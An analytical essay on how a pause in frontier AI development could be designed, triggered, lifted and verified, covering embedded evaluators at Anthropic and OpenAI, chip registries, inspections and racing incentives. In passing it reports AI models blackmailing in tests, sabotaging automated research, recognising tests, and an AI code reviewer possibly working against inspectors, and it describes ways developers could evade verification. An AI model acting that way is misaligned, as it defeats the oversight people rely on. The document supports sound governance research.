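False alarms would also be expensive. If five developers with similar models each went through four rounds of testing a year, and each round had a 5% chance of wrongly finding a danger, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 64%. Each false alarm would stop all five companies. Requiring a repeat test would cut the chance to about 5% if the errors were independent. But testing would take longer, and evaluators would miss some real dangers.

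Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause. In the loosest, developers make no commitment and stop only because of public pressure. In a pausing agreement, they sign a contract that obliges them to commission outside tests, tell one another about failures and stop until the safety thresholds are met. With a mutual auditor, each developer makes its own agreement with the same auditor, which tests everyone's models and tells all the developers when to stop. Finally, a law could require the pause. This would also remove the antitrust risk, which is greatest for the contract.

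A voluntary arrangement adds little to what companies can already do, and public pressure from the 2023 open letter stopped none of them. A shared auditor would apply the same tests to every company, but under a private arrangement a dissatisfied company could hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

### Which work would stop?

A pause can apply to any of the stages of building a model, or to the pace of the whole process.

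| What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|
| Training above a set size or capability | Releasing and using existing models, small experiments, building data centres |
| Public release | Training, internal use, and research with unreleased models |
| Internal use of new models | Training the next model, and research with older ones |
| Automated AI research | Research led by people, training and public release |
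| Progress above a set rate | All kinds of work, at a slower pace |

Stopping releases is the easiest kind of pause to observe, but it may hardly affect progress, as with Mythos. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was withholding Model 2 but not slowing development broadly.

Stopping internal use would affect research more directly. Mowshowitz says Anthropic already reviews new models before its staff use them widely, and that it first tried Model 2 in a few places with better controls. A complete stop would probably have to exempt testing, since nobody can show a model is safe without running it. A stop with that exemption would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which began during a test.

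Stopping only automated research would more directly target the danger Anthropic describes, but the boundary is hard to draw. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company would have to change how nearly all its engineers work if every use of Claude for AI development counted as automated research. If only fully autonomous research counted, engineers could continue it by approving each step. The parties would also have to decide whether safety research could continue, since a better way of training a model to follow instructions could make it more capable as well as safer.

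During a stop on large training runs, researchers can still find improvements to use when it ends. The stop also needs a minimum size for the runs it covers, because most AI research involves training small models.

A cap on the rate of progress would let all of this work continue. On Anthropic's example baseline, a cap of ninefold progress a year would let a company whose computing power grew sixfold improve its efficiency by only 1.5 times. To stay under the cap, it would have to leave chips idle or hold research back. If the cap applied to calendar years, a company could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January, and progress 81-fold in two months. A cap over any consecutive 12 months would prevent this.

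### What would lift it?

The simplest way to end a pause is to set a date, as the 2023 letter did with its six months. Developers can plan around a date and don't need to prove anything, but the pause will end whether or not anyone has made the models safer.

A pause could end when a condition is met, and the condition has to suit the trigger. After an incident, developers could resume once they had found and fixed the cause. If a dangerous ability caused the pause, the model would usually still have it at the end, so developers would have to show that their safeguards were strong enough or that they had removed the ability. If a ceiling on computing power caused the pause, somebody would have to decide that a higher ceiling was safe.

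It is less obvious how to end a pause that was triggered by a jump in the pace of progress. Progress slows once developers stop, so a rule that lifted the pause when the rate fell below the threshold would lift it almost at once, even if the models and their safeguards had not changed. A better condition would be that developers can oversee the automated research that caused the jump. They could show this, for instance, by catching deliberate sabotage in a trial.

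Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead has a similar condition. But the delay also ends if Anthropic loses its lead, so a rival's progress could end it even if the danger hasn't changed.

Developers would spend a pause trying to pass whatever tests were published as conditions for resuming. Anthropic's experience with blackmail by its models showed that training on material similar to a test can hide a fault instead of fixing it. Evaluators could keep some tests secret and use new ones each time a developer applied to resume.

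A condition for ending a pause can also be too strict. Nobody can prove that a model will never do serious harm, so a pause that required such proof would never end. The proposed prohibition on superintelligence would be nearly as hard to lift, because lifting it requires a consensus that a determined minority might be able to block for decades. Supporters of a permanent ban may not mind, but developers are unlikely to accept a temporary pause on those terms.

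### Who would decide?

A developer that has paused is a poor judge of whether it may resume, because it loses money every week it waits. Its rivals are also poor judges, because they may gain if it stays paused. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties govern all frontier developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. Felstead notes that, as Anthropic acknowledges, no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide that a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

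METR has some experience with the technical half of the job. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. It found that the staff survey behind the claim was too small and badly framed, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR did not think the report supported its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

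If Anthropic had needed METR's permission to resume, a rule requiring the developer to make an adequate argument would have prolonged the pause even though METR thought the risk was very low. Under a rule based on the risk itself, Anthropic could have resumed using evidence that somebody else had gathered. The stricter rule seems better for a pause because it gives the developer a reason to produce good evidence, and the extra delay should be short in a case like this one.

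Outside judgement is also slow. METR published its review of the August risk report on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report's assessment applied to. By METR's estimate, the length of task that models can handle doubles in about that time. A judge who took that long to decide whether to start a pause would be ruling on models the developer had already replaced. The delay is less dangerous in deciding whether to end a pause, provided the models don't change in the meantime.

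An agreement would have to specify what happens while the judge is deciding. If a pause lapses unless the judge renews it, a developer can gain by handing over its evidence late. If it continues until the judge lifts it, an overworked or overcautious judge could hold up a company's work for months by not deciding. For the most dangerous abilities, work should probably stay paused until the judge decides, with a deadline for publishing the decision and a right for the developer to appeal to a different body.

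## How could developers check that others had stopped?

Suppose Google announced that it had stopped training large models, and OpenAI wanted to be sure before stopping too. OpenAI would need to know whether Google's declared computers were doing what Google said, and whether Google had any undeclared ones. Google could help with the first question by opening its data centres and records to inspection. It could do much less about the second, because it couldn't prove that it had no secret data centre.

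In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that detecting hidden work is a lower standard than verifying a stop, but that even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever cheats may take the lead. The chips are also general-purpose. An inspector who found a data centre full of busy chips during a pause couldn't conclude from that alone that the company was training a new model, because it would still be using its old models to answer customers.

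The checks also have to protect developers' secrets. Google won't let OpenAI's engineers read its training code, so most proposals rely on a third party, or on software that reports only whether a developer has broken a rule.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the only method that developers have begun to use. According to ABC News, a company gives a team of outsiders offices, access badges and company laptops. To check a pause on large training runs, the team could look at the system that assigns jobs to chips, see which jobs use the most computing power, and ask the staff responsible what those jobs are for.

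Outsiders who test only finished models can't verify that a developer has stopped training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They would also miss a company that kept training but released nothing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially.

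The terms for outside reviewers at Anthropic have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October but arranged earlier, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic has no veto under the new arrangement, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

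METR's November assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research is the best example so far of what this access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave the team free use of its models.

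Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing information, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic could not stop METR from stating its conclusions, but it could remove most of the reasons for them, so a rival deciding whether to stop its own training would have to trust METR's judgment.

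That might be good enough if every company trusts the same evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given one evaluator, METR, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### What OpenAI has allowed

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. It gives each assessor the internal resources its assessment needs, which can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms don't meet Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic.

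METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. These limits matter for checking a pause, because an evaluator who can see only one training run can't tell whether the company is doing another.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, examining how the company trains, tests and internally uses its models, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

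Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, which could be awkward in a pause. If an engineer told Apollo about a forbidden training run, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, which might be enough to alarm a rival, but it could not report what the engineer had said without other evidence.

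Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but a company that OpenAI might buy is an odd choice of evaluator for convincing OpenAI's rivals.

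### Are they like bank supervisors?

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators keep examiners on site at the largest banks, where they can demand documents and order changes, and the banks can't dismiss them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

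Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't properly independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Auditing rules would generally treat an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest.

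As Gyges says, METR can't regulate Anthropic, but checking a pause takes less power than regulating a company. The evaluators only need to see what is happening and tell others. If Anthropic threw them out halfway through a pause, its rivals would conclude that it had broken the pause. The evaluators' social ties to Anthropic are a more serious problem, because the arrangement works only if rivals in other companies, and perhaps other countries, believe what the evaluators report.

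Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to Amodei's proposal that evaluators certify that a company took "adequate time" over safety. It is much weaker against checking whether a company has stopped training, because an evaluator with access to the right records can check a claim such as "We have trained nothing above this size since March".

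For this reason, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising assessments around specific claims. It warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Even with good access, evaluators at Anthropic can't see the work other developers are doing.

### Inspecting data centres

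Developers would probably need governments to help check that others had stopped. Each party to an agreement could declare its large data centres, giving their locations, the number and type of chips, and what the chips are being used for. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and compare the declaration with purchase records and electricity bills. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often replace them. Inspections could therefore start before those tools are ready, if governments agreed to let inspectors in.

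Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each drawing 700 watts, use 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. The whole site might need about 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the buildings and cooling equipment, and a grid operator would notice the power demand.

Power use also gives some clue to what the chips are doing. Demand from customers rises and falls during the day, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step around the clock. But an operator could disguise one as the other by giving idle chips pointless work.

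Inspections only work if inspectors know where to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through challenge inspections, in which a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one. A country that suspected a hidden training run might be just as reluctant to make a public accusation, particularly if its evidence came from a spy.

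### Keeping track of chips

A registry would track chips from the factory onward. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so the manufacturer could record each one's serial number. Every owner could then report when a chip is sold, moved or scrapped, and inspectors would ask to see a random selection.

Inspectors wouldn't need to see many chips to detect cheating. Suppose a company has secretly moved 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips to another site. An inspector who asks to see 300 registered chips, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The company could move fewer chips with less risk of being caught, but it would then have less computing power to cheat with.

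Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted computer at a known location sends a chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the computer. This assumes that nobody has extracted the key and put it in a different machine.

A registry needs a rule about which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one approach, a compute threshold, which is the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. An agreement can set the threshold as a total number of operations or as a number of operations per second. A developer can evade a per-second limit by training on fewer chips for longer, since half as many chips can do roughly the same training run in twice the time.

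*How to Catch a GPU* considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break the rules. A registry would also miss smuggled chips. A great many chips have already been sold, and it would miss any sold before it began unless their owners reported them.

### Devices that record or limit use

Inspectors can see what chips are doing only on the day they visit, but monitoring devices could cover the rest of the year. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once.

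A feature built into each chip could keep a signed log of what the chip has run, or stop it from working unless its owner renews a licence. A separate device could sit on the cables between servers and cap the traffic between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering a customer's question takes far fewer chips working together. The cap could therefore make large training runs impractical while leaving chatbots running.

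Some of the parts of a verification system exist. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can produce a signed statement of their own configuration, but Nvidia designed this feature to protect customers' data, and an outsider can't use it to determine whether a job was a forbidden training run. Much of the rest still has to be built and tested against people who want to break it.

Those people would have an advantage, because they would own the building and could spend months alone with the device. Scher points to the poor record of digital rights management, the technology meant to stop people copying films and music. China would also have good reason to distrust an off switch in an American chip. A simpler device that both sides had inspected before installation seems more promising, since neither side would need to trust the other's chip designers.

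### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors could also check what a company says it computed by rerunning part of the computation. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this for training runs. The developer keeps the code and data, and saves copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy, so that it can't change the record later. The inspectors choose an interval at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at its start, and check whether they get the next copy.

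The same idea works for a pause. A company that says it used its chips only to answer customers' questions could hand over a log of the questions and answers. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of the questions on the declared model and compare the answers with the log. They would also check that the log accounts for all the computing power. For example, 100,000 chips running for a day provide 2.4 million chip-hours. If the logged work needed only 2 million, the company would have to explain the other 400,000.

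Repeating a small sample would take much less computing than the original work, but the results may not match exactly even if the developer is honest, because chips can round numbers in a slightly different order each time. Inspectors would have to allow a margin for this, which would give a cheating developer some room. The logs would also contain customers' private conversations, so the checking would have to take place somewhere sealed. Like the monitoring devices, this method applies only to chips that the inspectors know about.

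### Whistleblowers and spies

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective ways to detect hidden work, and both are available now. An agreement could offer anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator, for example, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

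Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, follow payments for rented chips and notice when well-known researchers disappear from public life. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, which is few enough to watch. Nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and banned interference with them.

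Whistleblowing works better against large projects. If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is about 87% with 200 people but only about 10% with ten. A secret project is therefore much less likely to be reported if AI can replace most of the staff.

Scher also suggests asking at least five employees from different parts of a company to sign regular statements that no forbidden work is under way. This would cost little and would make employees at an honest company hesitate to break the rules, but it would do little against a determined state. Whistleblowers face far greater danger in authoritarian countries, so democracies may reveal more to their rivals through this method than they learn about them.

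### Research that needs no large training run

Most of these methods are best at finding large collections of chips. But developers also make progress by finding better algorithms, which can take little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A server with eight H100s draws about as much electricity as an electric shower, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world.

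Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. They also need a large training run to turn a good idea into a powerful model. Inspectors could therefore review the code for any training still allowed on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody had published before the pause. A developer that invented a method on a hidden server would risk discovery if it used the method in a declared data centre, though it could still save the method for when the pause ended.

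Scher's catalogue has 28 mechanisms for restrictions on research, many of which would apply inside known AI companies. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only the parts that seem to break the rules, so that no human inspector sees the rest. Somebody would have to check that the company submitted all its code and that the AI reviewer was neither fooled nor working against the inspection. Researchers could register their plans in advance. Evaluators could also test the company's models for improvements that the permitted work doesn't explain, but models increasingly recognise tests, and nobody can predict well how much a given amount of work should improve them.

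These measures would be extremely intrusive. Others include monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces without personal phones, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. But an agreement could work without catching everyone who broke it. Scher guesses that if frontier research became a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative.

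AI-run research is the hardest case to check. A secret project currently needs both human experts and chips, and either may expose it. Once AI systems can do the research, such a project will need only chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an earlier survey, concentrated on unauthorised development and left the detection of unauthorised uses of existing models for future work. That now looks like a large gap, because existing models already do a growing share of AI research.

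AI companies could scan everything their models read and write for signs of forbidden research, much as they already scan for help with weapons. Monitoring AI systems this intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so Scher thinks scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. He also suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. It is late to start doing this, because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Companies could still try to stop such models from spreading, but Scher doubts that their security could withstand a well-resourced state.

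A slowdown would be harder to check than a stop, because inspectors would have to measure the pace of ongoing training instead of looking for any large training run. METR's stay at Anthropic shows how imprecise such measurements are. METR's central benchmark estimate was that progress had reached 1.9 times the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times, so a company could promise to halve its pace, not do it, and still fall within the margin of error.

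### The missile treaty

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles and their locations, inspectors checked the lists, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Short-notice inspections continued for another ten years. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to watch what came out.

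Many of the methods used to verify missile treaties would carry over to AI. Governments could declare data centres as they declared missile bases, and put inspectors at chip factories. American inspectors in the Soviet Union could X-ray missile canisters, because part of a permitted missile looked like part of a banned one. Inspectors at a data centre would have similar trouble telling permitted work from forbidden work.

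But the treaty banned an entire class of weapon with no civilian use, so finding even one proved a violation. Finding an AI chip wouldn't prove that a developer had broken a pause, because chips have other uses. The treaty also began with two governments that owned all the missiles, whereas a pause would involve private companies in several countries. And one hidden missile would hardly have changed the balance of power, while Anthropic fears that one hidden training run could decide who leads in AI.

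Verification may also take too long to set up. Anthropic says that arms control arrangements took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* makes the same point and calls the history of arms control an inadequate model. Detecting a violation may not stop it, either. American intelligence found evidence that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and didn't stop, and the United States withdrew from the treaty five years later.

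The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model, because its inspectors' work is much closer to inspecting a data centre. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary industrial uses, so inspectors visit commercial factories and check that the owners are using the chemicals as declared.

### What could be ready, and for how long?

The Anthropic Institute promised in June to work on verification but does not appear to have published any research on it since. The embedded evaluators are so far Anthropic's main practical contribution.

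| Method | Status in December 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic; a limited pilot at OpenAI | Work outside the company or the agreed access |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Available now | Small, loyal or automated projects |
| Data centre inspections | Feasible now, but need an agreement between governments | Undeclared sites |
| Power monitoring | Feasible now for large sites | Small clusters and disguised work |
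| Chip registry | Proposal | Older, smuggled and consumer chips |
| Devices on chips or networks | Some parts exist; most need development | Chips without a device |
| Re-running computations | Proposal | Work on undeclared chips |
| AI review of research code | Similar tools look for bugs; needs adapting | Code that nobody submits |

A few American companies could probably begin a short pause on very large training runs with the checking methods available now. Their main data centres are hard to hide, and many employees would know if training continued. METR already has a team inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to a more limited pilot. None of this would give much confidence that a secret government project, or research on a few servers, had stopped.

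The checks may also become less useful as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries while the supply of computing power keeps growing. With more chips, a country that cheats can reach the level where development paused sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. For example, suppose a hidden project needs 12 months to catch up and inspectors take four months to find it. The other country then has eight months to respond. If doubling the project's chips cuts the 12 months to six, the other country has only two months.

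In Gan's model, cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. It lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also do matching safety research that each can verify, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These months depend on the model's assumptions. Governments could prolong cooperation by limiting the production of new chips during the pause, or by using the first months to develop better ways to check compliance.

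## What happens if only some developers slow down?

Inspectors who can confirm that rivals have stopped may be enough to get a developer to stop too, if it is willing to stop as long as the others do. If a developer would rather keep racing even then, inspectors can only tell the others that it is cheating.

### Two developers and two games

Slowing AI is a collective action problem, in which everyone does what seems best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose companies A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. The table ranks the outcomes for A from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and B's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

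| What happens | A's ranking if it mostly wants to win | A's ranking if it mostly fears a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A slows down, B races | 1 | 1 |

Two companies, A and B, that mostly want to win are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Inspections alone can't fix this. The companies would also need a penalty for racing large enough to make slowing down the better choice.

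If company A mostly fears a catastrophe, it is in a stag hunt, or assurance game. It prefers to slow down if company B does, and races only because it expects B to race. If A's rankings of the outcomes are treated as scores, A should slow down whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If being left behind is much worse, scoring −2 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 80% sure. That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If four rivals are each 90% likely to slow down and decide independently, the chance that all four do is only about 66%.

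A rough calculation shows how dangerous racing has to be before a company would rather slow down with its rival. Suppose winning is worth 100 to company A, while coming second and a catastrophe are both worth nothing. If both companies slow down, A has an even chance of winning and there is a 5% risk of catastrophe, so A can expect 47.5. If A races while its rival slows down, its chance of winning rises to 90%, and racing is the better choice unless the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 47%. If coming second is worth 50, that threshold falls to 25%. A company could believe that racing carried a 20% risk of catastrophe and still prefer to race. A company that thought a catastrophe was far worse than losing would prefer to slow down at a lower risk.

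In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five conditions that help developers cooperate: they trust one another, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose little if they cooperate and a rival doesn't, they gain little by not cooperating when a rival does, and they all lose heavily if nobody cooperates. Sharing the benefits of AI more widely would help with several of these, because developers would lose less by coming second.

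Evidence of danger also matters. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that "absent very strong evidence of danger" both the United States and China would have good reason to keep going, since AI is so valuable economically and militarily. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence of danger, and it influenced at least a few executives. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the two countries are already in the second game, because if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is also dangerous enough that each country should prefer that nobody builds it yet. This argument is persuasive only if both governments believe in the danger as strongly as the power.

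*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race and finds that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about one another's progress. A team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. This suggests that evaluators should report whether a company has kept its promises, but say as little as possible about how advanced its models are.

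### The case for and against stopping alone

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because it thinks that a pause by one developer alone only changes who leads, and may let the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves.

Anthropic is right that a lone pause wouldn't gain much time. If it paused while two months ahead of OpenAI, the frontier would stand still for two months until OpenAI caught up, then advance at its old speed. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is less than a month, the pause would gain less than a month. But a lone pause makes the world less safe only if the company that takes the lead is noticeably more careless, and Anthropic doesn't say in its policy which rivals it has in mind.

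Amodei's "race to the top" is a good reply to Anthropic's argument. In November Amodei called its effects "very strong" and wrote that it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. If so, a pause by the leader ought to spread too. The evidence so far is mixed. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators the same day Amodei announced them. But when Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit that same day. Evaluators are a small burden on a company, and rivals are probably slower to copy a practice that could make them lose their position.

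A pause by one developer might also persuade governments to act, because a company that gives up revenue is more believable than one that publishes a warning and keeps training. Karnofsky, however, expects that a company pausing alone would look alarmist. No leading developer has paused alone for long enough to show which effect it would have.

Followers would also have less to copy, because they read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train their models on its models' answers. The essay *America First* concludes that slowing American developers would very plausibly slow Chinese open models too, based on rough estimates by the researcher Gavin Leech of what explains those models' success. The essay concedes that Leech may not be very confident in the numbers, but the direction seems right.

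Every competitor can make the same argument as Anthropic. OpenAI can say that stopping would give Anthropic the lead, and Google can say the same about OpenAI. To make the argument, a company needs only to believe that it is more careful than the others, and most people at these companies probably do believe that about their own. If every company accepts the argument, none will stop, even if all of them would be glad to stop together.

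A different problem with an agreed slowdown is that it suits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would reassure the leading company, but a company in second place would want something in return for staying there.

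### Sacks's objection

David Sacks told Amodei and Altman that their own companies make up the frontier, so if they don't want superintelligence, they can agree among themselves not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told them to stop asking for a government approval process and for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". In his view, product liability and market pressure already discipline them.

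Sacks has a point about the companies' excuses. Anthropic can lengthen its waiting period without anyone's permission, and a few companies train most of the best models, so a slowdown by those few would matter. But he treats them as one company. Each has to worry about the others, and advice to slow down doesn't change the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma. An approval process would apply to all of them, but Sacks wants them to stop requesting one. Liability may not be enough either, since a company pays damages only after the harm and couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

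Sacks may not have meant it as advice. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

### How much can democracies slow down?

Even if every American developer slowed down, Chinese developers could keep racing. Amodei told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would "just jump ahead" if America slowed itself down. In his September essay, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He reasoned, as quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they got through safely they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

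*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier, Amodei had called pausing "undesirable". He now seems to object mainly to a pause that leaves China out.

Suppose, for example, that the followers are six months behind and the leaders halve their speed. Over the next 12 months the followers make 12 months of progress and the leaders make six, so they draw level. The leaders have reached that point six months later than they would have at full speed, a delay the same length as their original lead.

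Leaders with a six-month lead can delay their progress by six months before the followers catch up, however much they slow down. If their lead is *L* months and they run at a fraction *s* of full speed while the followers continue at full speed, the gap closes by (1 − *s*) months every month and disappears after *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months. The leaders give up progress at the same rate, so by then they have given up *L* months in total.

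| Leaders' speed | Months until followers draw level | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | 6 |
| Half | 12 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 24 | 6 |
| Nine-tenths | 60 | 6 |

The leading developers can choose when to use their lead to slow down, but slowing down more gently doesn't make the lead bigger. Using it now gives researchers more time with models whose reasoning they can still follow, while saving it lets developers slow down later, when the models may be more dangerous.

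### What would change the result?

The calculation assumes that the followers' speed doesn't depend on the leaders, which is probably wrong. Suppose half of the followers' progress comes from copying the leaders. When the leaders halve their speed, the followers slow to three-quarters of their original speed. They close the gap by a quarter of a month each month and take 24 months to draw level, so the leaders gain 12 months of delay instead of six. The delay could be longer still, because the followers would have less to copy as they got closer, which would slow them further.

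One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Followers can distill only the models that leaders release, so withholding a model can slow them even if the leaders keep working on it.

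If somebody steals the weights of the leaders' best model, the followers catch up at once. If this happens three months after the leaders halve their speed, they have gained a month and a half of delay and have no lead left to gain more. The thieves would still need enough chips to run the model, and they might not know how to build the next one. But in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take much of it overnight. Parrack adds that a slowdown would give American companies time to improve their security, which seems a sensible first use of a lead.

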